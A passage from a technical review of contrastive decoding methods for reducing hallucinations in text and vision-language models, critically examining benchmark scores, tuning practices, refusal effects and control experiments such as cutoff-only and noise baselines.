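2. It runs a copy of the model on the same text, but with a meaningless placeholder in place of each token whose confidence was above the high threshold. This leaves the copy less certain about what comes next.
3. If the confidence for the next token is below the low threshold, it combines the two sets of logits with the (1 + α), −α rule.
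4. Otherwise it uses the model's own logits unchanged.

Tang and colleagues tested this on four mathematics competitions with three Qwen3 models, averaging eight attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by 1.7 to 5 points. Solutions to problems from AIME, an American competition, became much shorter, while those for the other two competitions stayed about the same length. They chose the thresholds on the 2025 AIME problems and reused them for the other tests, which makes the gains there more convincing. The choice matters, since one of the four pairs of thresholds they tried gave the 8B model no gain on AIME 2025.

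None of these tests measured factual accuracy. Calculation errors may well occur where the model is uncertain, but a model can repeat a myth with complete confidence, and this method would then not correct it. The plausibility cutoff has the same weakness.

Other methods vary the strength of the contrast instead of switching it on and off. DeCoRe strengthens the contrast when entropy is high. AdaCAD, a version of context-aware decoding, strengthens it when the predictions with and without the passage differ more. Lee and colleagues compared AdaCAD with the original fixed-strength method on six models.

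| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding, fixed strength | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |

AdaCAD avoided the loss on ordinary passages but kept less than half of the gain on contradictory ones. Lee and colleagues did better on both kinds of passage by giving two comparators separate fixed weights. Varying the strength at each step therefore doesn't replace the need for a comparator that targets the right errors.

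### A tuning procedure

Published settings are a poor starting point for a new system, partly because researchers sometimes choose the best of many settings on the same test they report, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Sheng and colleagues' main TruthfulQA scores, for example, are identical to those at the best weight in their sweep. Yang and colleagues don't mention separate data for CDT's grid search either.

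Lee and colleagues offer a better model. They drew 1,000 examples from each task, used 200 to choose the weights and tested on the other 800, after removing any whose question also appeared among the 200. They applied the same selection rule to every method and then ran the chosen weights on a further benchmark that had played no part in the choice. A developer could adapt their approach as follows:

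1. Collect questions like those users will ask, including ones the target already answers well and ones it should decline. Set aside 200 or more for tuning and keep the rest for a final test.
2. Run the target alone, with greedy decoding and at several temperatures. If a lower temperature gives the same gain in factuality, a comparator isn't worth its cost.
3. Start with a net exponent of 1, either by setting β equal to γ or by using the (1 + α), −α rule, and with δ at 0.1. This lets the developer adjust the strength without also changing the sharpness of ordinary words.
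4. Decide how large a rise in refusals, repetition or perplexity is acceptable, and how large a fall in length, variety or general accuracy.
5. Try strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on written answers. Record factuality and every symptom in the table above for each strength, and count how many correct answers become wrong.
6. Discard any strength that breaks the limits. Among the rest, choose the weakest whose factuality is close to the best. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point lead is no reason to prefer a stronger setting.
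7. Vary δ around the chosen strength, since a strict cutoff can hide the effect of a bad weight and a loose one can let absurd words through.
8. Have people read a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them, including the ones with the highest perplexity.
9. Fix the settings and run the final test once, along with a general test such as MMLU.

The best strength also depends on how often each kind of question comes up. In Lee and colleagues' tests, their method had the best weighted average unless more than 82% of passages contradicted the model's memory. Above that share, context-aware decoding did better because its larger gain on contradictory passages outweighed the harm it did on ordinary ones. A developer who tunes only on questions the target model gets wrong will choose too high a strength for users who mostly ask questions the model gets right.

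## Measuring whether the answers are more factual

Tuning a comparator requires a factuality score, but each of the common scores can rise without the model's answers becoming more accurate.

### Choosing an answer is not writing one

On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the model only scores answers that people have written, so the test can't detect damage to the text the model generates. Without a plausibility cutoff, the system in the Pennsylvania example would usually write "banana", but it would still pass a multiple-choice question that offered only the two cities.

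Even when the text is readable, picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B the same difficult mathematics problems as multiple-choice questions and as questions requiring a written answer. Agreement between the two formats on whether the model was correct was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer.

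In their alternative, answer matching, the model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97. The reference matters more than the size of the judge, since DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to match, but on two sets of academic questions, recent models also agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

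### Clues in the answer options

A model can sometimes pick the true option without knowing the fact. Chandak and colleagues describe an earlier case study of TruthfulQA in which choosing the "odd one out" gave high accuracy without seeing the question. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, introduced a binary version. Each question has one correct answer and one incorrect answer that expresses the misconception, with similar format and length where possible. The published MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores for ICD, RCD and CDT all come from the older version.

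In the binary version, an answer's wording still contains clues to whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the question, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the negation count lowered this to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

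Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on half of the answer pairs from the binary version, without the questions, and it scored 83% on the other half. That score is harder to interpret than one based on the six features, because a language model can often use knowledge that the features don't contain to classify a full sentence about watermelon seeds as true without the question.

A comparator could raise accuracy through these clues without any training on TruthfulQA. Suppose the target opens an answer with "No" 30% of the time and the comparator does so only 10% of the time. With equal weights, the subtraction triples the score of every answer that begins with "No". In 100 pairs, this would help about 25 true answers and 6 false ones, so accuracy would probably rise even though the system had learned nothing about the facts. The same boost would cause errors on questions whose correct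 answer is "Yes". Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with and without an opening negation would show how much of a gain comes from this effect.

Namjoo and colleagues also made a cleaner set, TruthfulQA-476. Their program repeatedly removes the pair that most reinforces the difference in wording, refits the classifier, and stops when the clues are nearly useless. It then restores any pairs that don't make the clues useful again. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier is right 52.2% of the time.

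The ranking of 14 open models hardly changed on the cleaned set (rank correlation 0.915), so the clues probably don't explain most differences between ordinary models. This result offers weaker reassurance about comparators, because they can change how a single model scores one style of answer relative to another.

### How the scores are normalised

A contrastive method can score a whole answer in two ways. The simpler one adds up log t − log h over the answer's tokens, where t and h are the probabilities the target and comparator models assign to each token. The other first applies a softmax at every token, as the system would when generating text. This subtracts log Z at each step, where Z is the sum of t/h over all eligible tokens.

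The choice can determine which answer ranks first. In this invented example, every token has log t − log h = 0.5 and log Z = 1.5.

| Answer | Tokens | Score without softmax | Share | Score with softmax | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1.0 | 27% | −2.0 | 88% |
| False | 4 | 2.0 | 73% | −4.0 | 12% |

The comparator treats all tokens alike, so it provides no information about which answer is true. The difference in length between the answers determines the result, and applying the softmax reverses the effect of that difference.

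In *DoLa*, Chuang and colleagues (2023) report that leaving out the softmax raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 52.2 to 63.8. Ordinary decoding scored 40.6, so half of DoLa's gain on MC2 depends on this choice. MC1 rose only from 31.9 to 32.2. They left out the softmax only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, because doing so didn't help on other datasets. MC2 scores for two methods are therefore comparable only if both teams normalised them the same way.

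MC2 also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a question has one true answer and one false one, and the true answer is twice as probable, MC2 is 67%. Doubling both log scores makes the ratio four to one and raises MC2 to 80%, but MC1 and MC3 don't change because the order is the same. Sakai and colleagues found that layer choices that concentrate the score on one true answer do better on MC1, while those that spread it more evenly across the true answers do better on MC2 and MC3. A paper that reports only one of the three can therefore make either kind of method look better, depending on which one it reports.

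### Recognising hallucinations

Yang and colleagues also tested whether CDT helps a model recognise hallucinations. In KNIGHT-Judge, one of their two tests, the model must say whether the reply in each of 616 dialogues contains a hallucination. Each reply is chosen at random from a factual and a hallucinated version. CDT had the highest F1 score, 65.77, compared with 51.58 for the target model alone.

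F1 combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated replies that the system flags. Yang and colleagues report a precision of 50.60%, a recall of 93.95% and an accuracy of 50.16%. These figures are enough to work out the share of hallucinated replies, p:

1. The system correctly flags 0.9395p of all replies.
2. With a precision of 50.60%, it must flag 0.9395p / 0.5060 = 1.857p in total, so 0.917p are false alarms.
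3. It misses 0.0605p, which brings its errors to 0.978p.
4. An accuracy of 50.16% means that errors make up 49.84% of replies, so p is about 0.51.

Now consider a program that answers "hallucinated" every time. Its precision is 51% and its recall is 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.51 × 1 / (0.51 + 1) = 67.5%

Giving the same answer for every reply beats CDT on both F1 and accuracy on the first test. The second test, Alpaca-Judge, has 600 responses to general requests, half of them hallucinated. The constant answer has an F1 of 66.7 on this test, compared with 62.34 for CDT.

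The published percentages also correspond to whole numbers of replies, which show what the systems did.

| Test | System | Hallucinated replies flagged | Factual replies flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNIGHT-Judge | Target alone | 180 of 288 (62.5%) | 230 of 328 (70.1%) | 45.1% | 51.6 |
| KNIGHT-Judge | CDT | 295 of 314 (93.9%) | 288 of 302 (95.4%) | 50.2% | 65.8 |
| KNIGHT-Judge | Always "hallucinated" | 100% | 100% | 51.0% | 67.5 |
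| Alpaca-Judge | CDT | 264 of 300 (88.0%) | 283 of 300 (94.3%) | 46.8% | 62.3 |
| Alpaca-Judge | Always "hallucinated" | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7 |

CDT flagged factual replies slightly more often than hallucinated ones on both tests. On Alpaca-Judge, the difference is larger than chance would normally produce, and reversing all of CDT's verdicts would have raised its accuracy to 53.2%. The gain in F1 on KNIGHT-Judge comes mostly from labeling about 95% of replies "hallucinated" instead of 67%. If Yang and colleagues counted factual replies as the positive class, the labels swap but the conclusion is the same.

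The target and CDT also seem to have used different random samples, since their figures imply 288 and 314 hallucinated replies, respectively. On both tests, all nine systems compared had a lower F1 score than giving the same answer every time would achieve.

In the ablation, removing the truthful comparator lowered F1 on KNIGHT-Judge by 11 points, more than any other change did. But F1 here largely reflects how often a system outputs "hallucinated", so the drop is not good evidence that the comparator helps a model tell true from false.

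Tests with natural-looking pairs can instead be too easy. False answers in HaluEval's question-answering set are so much longer than true ones that the six-feature classifier, when it scores one random answer of each kind, ranks the pair correctly 97.3% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a newer test, HaluBench, has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from this set. To show that a system writes fewer false statements, researchers have to check what it writes, even if they have a sound recognition test.

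### Long answers and refusals

FActScore checks written text, but it measures only the share of facts that are supported. Suppose a biography has 30 facts, 18 of them supported, for a score of 60%. Deleting eight false facts and two true ones raises the score to 80%. That may be a good exchange, but the score alone doesn't show that the reader has lost two true facts.

Refusals also affect the score, because FActScore leaves them out. ICD raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score but made the model refuse slightly more often. The last two columns below estimate how many facts a user gets from 100 requests, by multiplying the averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

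| System | Biographies written | Facts per biography | FActScore | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8 | 1,093 | 620 |
| 7B chat with ICD | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3 | 1,115 | 567 |
| 13B chat | 77.0% | 37.6 | 52.5 | 1,520 | 1,375 |
| 70B chat | 50.5% | 42.8 | 64.4 | 1,392 | 769 |

By this estimate, ICD cut unsupported facts by about 9% and slightly increased supported ones. The improvement is modest but useful, and shorter biographies alone don't explain the higher score.

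The small fall in coverage could still account for some of the gain. If ICD's only effect were to decline 1.4 of the 37.5 biographies, and those contained no supported facts, the average for the rest would be 37.5 × 63.8 / 36.1, or 66.3, which would account for the whole gain. If the declined biographies were 30% accurate, the average would be 65.1, which would account for about half. The first case is very unlikely, and GPT-4's preference for ICD's biographies on factuality suggests that some of the gain is real. Scoring only the people whom both versions wrote about would show how much.

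With ICD, the 7B model scores higher than the 70B model on FActScore, as Zhang and colleagues also note. But the 70B model gives about a quarter more supported facts per 100 requests, along with about a third more unsupported ones. Which model is better depends on how much a false statement would harm the user.

Huang separates these effects for systems that either answer a question or decline:

errors per question asked = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers

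Suppose system A answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 20 of those wrong, while system B answers 40 and gets 12 wrong. B makes fewer errors per question asked (12% against 20%), but more of the answers it gives are wrong (30% against 25%). Either system can therefore look more reliable if only one of these rates is reported. For long answers, the number of facts also matters, because two systems can write about the same people but include very different amounts of information.

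### True but useless answers

TruthfulQA's written version scores truth and informativeness separately because an answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but gives no information. Sheng and colleagues' results for ordinary contrastive decoding, ICD and RCD show why both scores are needed, and why even the two averages together are not enough.

Contrastive decoding has the highest truth score of the three but by far the lowest informativeness score. Sheng and colleagues' combined score appears to be the share of answers that are both true and informative. For contrastive decoding it is 19.23, which matches neither the harmonic mean of the two separate scores (52.8) nor their product (29.7).

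Together with the separate scores, it gives the breakdown below.

| Method | True and informative | True but uninformative | False | Truth among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 19% | 51% | 30% | 46% |
| ICD | 41% | 22% | 37% | 53% |
| RCD | 48% | 20% | 32% | 60% |

Contrary to the first impression, the last column shows that contrastive decoding's informative answers are true less than half the time, the lowest rate of the three methods. RCD's advantage over ICD also becomes clearer. RCD gives more answers that are both true and informative, gives fewer false ones, and refuses about as often.

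A combined score can rise while truthfulness falls. Huang highlights a result from *DoLa* in which contrasting layers raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score rose because the share that were informative increased from 69.0% to 92.4%. A developer might want that change in a system that refuses too often, but it also makes more of the answers false.

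### Tuning on the test

Scores are also inflated when researchers choose a method's settings using the same questions on which they report its score. Suppose 12 settings all have a true accuracy of 45%. On 817 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 12 scores would be about 2.8 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same questions, which correlates their errors, but it can still be as large as one method's lead over another.

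Sheng and colleagues tested RCD with four sets of training data and three values of ε, which controls how far RCD shifts the comparator's training inputs. The table shows how much ε affects the results with the best training data for each test.

| Test | Greedy | ICD | RCD, ε = 0.01 | RCD, ε = 0.1 | RCD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 37.62 | 46.32 | 50.06 | 48.10 | 40.76 |
| FACTOR Expert | 66.10 | 68.64 | 69.92 | 71.61 | 78.81 |
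| TriviaQA | 46.50 | 50.88 | 51.03 | 50.99 | 51.17 |

The differences on the first two tests are too large to be mostly noise, so ε matters, but a high value works better on one test and a low value on the other. At ε = 1, RCD is well ahead of ICD on FACTOR Expert but more than five points behind it on TruthfulQA. The paper's list of final settings gives ε = 0.1 for TruthfulQA, although the reported score is the one for ε = 0.01.

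The best training data also differs between tests. With a comparator trained on false summaries, RCD gets its best MC1, 50.06, but does no better than greedy decoding on any of the three parts of FACTOR, even with ε chosen separately for each. So RCD's main results don't all come from a single system that a developer could build. Sheng and colleagues chose ICD's training data in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but RCD had three times as many versions to choose from.

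CDT uses the same pair of comparators for every task, but its decoding settings vary between tests, and Yang and colleagues don't report using separate data to choose them. They also chose four adapters and 32 prototypes after comparing scores on the evaluation tasks. CDT's 4.4-point lead over ICD on MC1 may hold up in a fairer test, but its lead of less than a point over RCD is very weak evidence that CDT is better.

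Splitting the test avoids much of this problem. Chuang and colleagues chose DoLa's range of layers on one half of TruthfulQA, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They chose the same range both times, which suggests the choice was stable. But they needed later layers for TruthfulQA and earlier ones for FACTOR, so a developer still can't assume that a setting chosen on one task will suit another.

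The size of a lead alone also doesn't show how certain it is. RCD's advantage over ICD on MC1 is about 31 questions. If RCD fixed 60 of ICD's errors and introduced 29 new ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it fixed 200 and introduced 169, the lead would be the same but could easily be due to chance. Publishing each method's result on every question would let readers tell these cases apart.

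### A reporting checklist

Newer tests address some of these weaknesses. TruthfulQA-476 removes most of the clues in the answers' wording. A companion set has 131 misconception questions in which the false answer is worded the way true ones usually are. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on the full binary TruthfulQA got 26.7% of these right, far below chance. A method that does well on TruthfulQA but badly on this set is probably relying on wording.

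The 2025 benchmark HalluLens separates hallucination from factual error, which helps distinguish a model that knows more from one that declines to answer more often. The 2026 recall test by Calderon and colleagues includes four questions about each fact, so a model can't pass by favouring one phrasing. For systems that may decline to answer, Huang recommends tests with both answerable and unanswerable questions, such as Abstain-QA and RefusalBench, because they reveal needless refusals as well as unwarranted answers.

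The measured gain also depends on the model being tested. According to Sun, layer contrast and a related method raised the TruthfulQA scores of base or lightly tuned LLaMA models by 12 to 33 points. Instruction-tuned models already score 61% to 76% under Sun's judge, which leaves less room for improvement. A study of comparators should therefore include a current instruction-tuned model.

| Part of the evaluation | What to report | What to check it against |
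|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MC1, MC2 and MC3, and whether a softmax precedes the sum | TruthfulQA-476, and the same test with the questions hidden |
| Recognition | Counts of correct and incorrect verdicts for true and false items | A program that always gives the same answer |
| Short written answers | Numbers correct, wrong and declined | Answer matching with a recent model, plus a sample graded by people |
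| Long answers | Requests answered, facts per answer, and supported and unsupported facts per 100 requests | FActScore on only the topics that both systems covered |
| Truth and informativeness | The share of answers in each of the four combinations | The target alone, judged by the same model |
| Refusals | Needless refusals and unwarranted answers | Paired answerable and unanswerable questions |
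| Settings | Every setting tried, the data used to choose, and one shared setting for all tests | Questions that played no part in the choice |
| Comparison between methods | Questions that each method alone gets right | The difference that chance would produce |

The same judge has to score both a method and its baseline. Zhang and colleagues and Bi and colleagues used different judges, and their FActScores for plain Llama-2-7B-Chat differ by about 12 times the gain from ICD, so a score from one paper can't serve as a baseline in another.

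## Testing whether the comparison causes the gain

A factuality score can rise even if the comparator supplies no information about truth. The cutoff may remove unlikely words, the scoring rule may make sampling less random, or the subtraction may favour one type of answer. The strongest evidence that this happens comes from models that answer questions about images. Researchers replaced the comparators with cruder substitutes and often got equal or higher scores.

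### Three ways to weaken an image model

The critics examined three methods that need no training. Each uses the (1 + α), −α rule, usually with α = 1 and a cutoff of δ = 0.1. The comparator is the target model itself, weakened in one of these ways:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding puts a misleading instruction before the question and leaves the image intact. It has no connection with Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, the method called ICD here.
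- Self-introspective decoding (SID) changes neither input. After the early layers, it keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention and runs the remaining layers on those.

A model that can't process an image properly should predict what such images usually contain, like a fork on a dinner table. Subtracting its predictions from the target model's should then remove these guesses and leave the predictions based on the image itself.

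Most of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The object is in the image for half of the questions, and answering "yes" when it is absent counts as a hallucination.

### A push towards "yes"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) ran VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The table shows results for COCO photographs, where the absent objects are random, and GQA photographs, where the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those shown. The last two columns can be calculated from the other two, because the right answer is "yes" exactly half the time.

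| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Answers "yes" | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| COCO, random | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 80.2% | 4.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
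| GQA, adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often. This raised accuracy on the first set, where the model had answered "no" too often, and lowered it on the second, where it already answered "yes" too often. Hallucinations increased on both sets. On the first, VCD nearly quadrupled them, and accuracy rose only because the model also recognised more of the objects that were present.

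Subtracting the comparator moves answers towards "yes" because the comparator itself leans towards "no". With a noisy image, the model said "yes" to only 28.2% of the questions in the first set. The same calculation gives 1.5% for questions about absent objects, which is lower than the target's rate. The noise made the model miss objects instead of inventing them.

Yin and colleagues then got the same gains without any comparator, using two different methods. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On COCO, the second method was more accurate than VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of question.

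### The cutoff under sampling

Many papers on these methods use sampling, so the cutoff can also raise the score by removing unlikely wrong answers. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model is asked about a phone that isn't in the image and assigns a probability of 8.8% to "yes" and 91.2% to "no". Plain sampling would give the wrong answer about one time in eleven. At δ = 0.1, "yes" would need at least 9.1% to be kept, so the cutoff removes it and the model always answers correctly, as it would under greedy decoding.

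To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues sampled with the cutoff but without a comparator. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points, averaged over three models and three sets of GQA questions. The full methods, which include the same cutoff, gained 2.0 points (VCD), 1.2 (SID) and 0.9 (instruction contrastive decoding). The cutoff alone did better than two of the methods and produced about 70% of VCD's gain. The rest of VCD's gain may not come from better vision, because VCD again increased the share of "yes" answers.

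In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues extended this test to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
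| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest hallucinations in all three models. For the two newer models, adding a comparator to the cutoff undid most or all of the cutoff's benefit. On LLaVA, SID did 1.6 points better than the cutoff alone, but with 500 images that difference could easily be due to chance.

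### Does the adjustment depend on the error?

A comparator that corrects hallucinations should affect wrong answers differently from right ones. Bendre and colleagues tested this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the questions the model had answered "yes" (about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly), they measured how far each method shifted the logit of "yes" relative to "no".

They summarise the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that the shift moves a randomly chosen hallucination further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means the shift separates the two no better than chance.

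| Method | AUC | Mean shift, hallucinated | Mean shift, correct | POPE accuracy | Accuracy with a constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% | 86.4% |

VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes", and its AUC was indistinguishable from chance. A stronger contrast would make this worse. SID also pushed hallucinated answers towards "yes", but it pushed correct answers harder. Instruction contrastive decoding pushed in the right direction, but its effects on hallucinated and correct answers differed by only 0.11, too little to matter when the model typically favoured "yes" by about 3.2.

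For the last column, Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's shifts with their average, so every question received the same shift regardless of its image. Accuracy rose for VCD and SID and barely changed for the third method. Greedy decoding alone scored 85.5%, and the best constant shift they found scored 86.9%, though they chose it using the test questions.

A test like this can miss a real effect, so they also tried a shift designed to be selective, based on a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether the object is present. The probe's AUC was about 0.89, so the model has the information that a correction would need. But the weakened copies have much of it too, and the subtraction largely cancels the information they share with the model.

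Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that the correction is unrelated to hallucination is too strong for SID, because an AUC of 0.691 is well above chance. They point out that whether an answer was hallucinated explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's shifts, but only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinated, so that figure would be low even for a fairly useful signal. They do show that on POPE a constant works better than SID's actual shifts.

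### Replacing the contrast with noise

Bendre and colleagues also generated captions with the contrast's adjustments replaced by random Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. They kept the cutoff on. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions contained invented objects, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, 51.5% did, compared with 51.8% for SID itself.

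This doesn't mean that noise reduces hallucination. The noise matched to VCD had a standard deviation of 0.38, which typically multiplies or divides a token's probability by less than 1.5. Noise that small should leave the cutoff-only method's score of 53.4% roughly unchanged, and it did. The paper also describes one random draw per step. If the program added the same draw to every token, the softmax would have cancelled it and the run would have repeated the cutoff-only test. Either way, VCD's real adjustments scored lower than little or no adjustment.

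Their last test examined the object words that the models wrote in the captions. All three methods had raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they had lowered them. But raising a word's logit makes the model more likely to write it, so this sample is biased towards words that the methods favoured. The effect also depends on the difference between the logits of true and false words, since raising both equally has no effect.

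Counting all ten leading candidates at each step is more informative. SID raised real objects more than invented ones in all three models, by 0.34 to 0.70 on average. For the other two methods, the difference was below 0.1 in either direction. SID's adjustments may therefore contain some useful information, even though its captions were no better than those from greedy decoding.

### Measuring the correction directly

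*CONCOR*, a benchmark published in November 2026, measures this difference directly. It has 2,000 images, each with a five-option question about which objects are present. For every option, it subtracts the comparator's logit from the target's before applying any cutoff. The contrast works in the right direction if the result is larger on average for true options than for false ones.

The benchmark adds a fourth method, AvisC, which alters the image's internal representation according to attention. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer, where ordinary decoding is 71.1% accurate.

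| Method | Right direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD also fails here, so its poor results don't depend on the POPE format. The other three methods do much better than expected from the critics' tests. The direction also predicts the effect of tripling the contrast, which improves the two methods that are nearly always right and worsens the two that are often wrong.

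Results for one model may not hold for another. Instruction contrastive decoding pointed in the right direction on 93.6% of questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B but on only 5.6% with InstructBLIP-13B. It also cut InstructBLIP-13B's accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC pointed in the right direction on more than 90% of questions with all four models.

*CONCOR* only partly answers the critics, because a comparator with no information could also score well on it. If the comparator gives all five options the same logit, the adjustment equals the target's logit minus a constant, so it favours the true option whenever the target does. At α = 1, the adjustment doubles every difference between the target's logits, which is equivalent to halving the temperature. If the target gives the true option 60% and one false option 40%, these become 69% and 31%.

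The accuracies in the table come from sampled answers, which become more accurate when sampling is less random, as long as the model usually ranks the correct answer first. Some of AvisC's gain could therefore come from a flat comparator making sampling less random. Greedy decoding would show whether it does, because a flat comparator can't change which option ranks first, but the main results don't include it.

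*CONCOR* also shows why scores for whole captions are hard to interpret. All the contrastive methods tested made captions more descriptive. In a separate experiment, starting a caption with extra descriptive words, but no extra objects, raised the share of captions with invented objects from 20.0% to 31.7%. A comparator can therefore affect later errors just by changing the style of earlier words. Similarly, a more detailed opening to a biography could call for details the model hasn't learned.

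### Control runs on text models

Controls on text-only models are more favourable to contrastive decoding, though mostly on tasks other than factual recall. O'Brien and Lewis, who use a small model as the comparator, tested the cutoff by itself on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The cutoff alone helped when the model sampled one solution per problem. When the model sampled several and took the most common answer, only the full method helped, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 solutions per problem.

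Taking the most common answer already removes many random slips, and the cutoff can prevent only such slips, so the remaining gain must come from the contrast. But the same settings lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 72.2% to 69.9% and on OpenBookQA, another test of factual recall, from 60.0% to 57.8%. An improvement in reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in factual recall.

Yu, So and Park (2026) used a noise control for text too. In *LoopCD*, they studied looped models, which run the same layers several times before choosing each token. Their method subtracts the predictions of an earlier pass. For the control, they added noise to the final internal state and subtracted the resulting predictions instead.

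| Test | Model | Greedy | Noise | Earlier pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Huginn | 33.2% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| GSM8K | Ouro-1.4B | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| StrategyQA | Huginn | 54.0% | 53.1% | 55.2% |
| StrategyQA | Ouro-1.4B | 64.0% | 64.7% | 66.8% |

The earlier pass outperformed noise on 17 of the 18 scores that Yu and colleagues report for mathematics, code and commonsense questions. They used the best setting for each method, which probably exaggerates all the gains but shouldn't add much to the earlier pass's lead over noise. Because greedy decoding and a comparator of the same form are both strong baselines, this is the clearest sign that the critics' result doesn't apply to all contrastive decoding.

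*DoLa* includes the closest control for factual tests. Subtracting a randomly chosen layer gave worse results than ordinary decoding, so the choice of comparator matters. But this doesn't show that DoLa's rule, which selects a layer at each token, is a good one. For LLaMA-7B, always subtracting layer 30 of 32 gave an MC1 of 34.5, compared with 32.2 for the rule.

*DeCoRe* includes a similar control that switches off random attention heads instead of retrieval heads, and reports that the results support the choice of retrieval heads. It also varies how many retrieval heads it switches off in the comparator. As the number grew, factual consistency improved in news summaries, but accuracy fell on questions answered from memory. Because the cutoff stays the same throughout, this pattern is useful evidence about cause. It suggests that the comparator does help the model use a document, but that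 switching off retrieval heads does little to help it recall stored facts.

### What carries over to trained comparators

The critics tested comparators made by damaging a model's input or its processing. ICD, RCD and CDT instead train their comparators on false statements, so the criticisms do not all apply to them equally.

The cutoff doesn't explain ICD's results on TruthfulQA, because Zhang and colleagues turned it off for that test and the model only scores fixed answers, without sampling. Their baseline for biographies was greedy decoding, which also involves no sampling, and ICD beat it by 2.5 points on FActScore. The argument that the cutoff helps by making sampling less random applies more to CDT's summaries, because Yang and colleagues sampled them at settings that strongly sharpen the distribution.

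The other argument, that the subtraction favours one type of answer, is a serious problem for TruthfulQA, where the equivalent of a push towards "yes" would be a push towards short answers or ones that open with "No". Using the untrained base model as the comparator gives about half of ICD's gain on MC1, so that half doesn't require training on false text.

Trained comparators do at least seem to fabricate. When Zhang and colleagues added ICD's comparator instead of subtracting it, the output included an invented childhood. However, they give no score for this reversed method, and a comparator can invent a childhood without sharing the target's particular mistakes. VCD's comparator would fail the equivalent test, because it names fewer absent objects than the target does.

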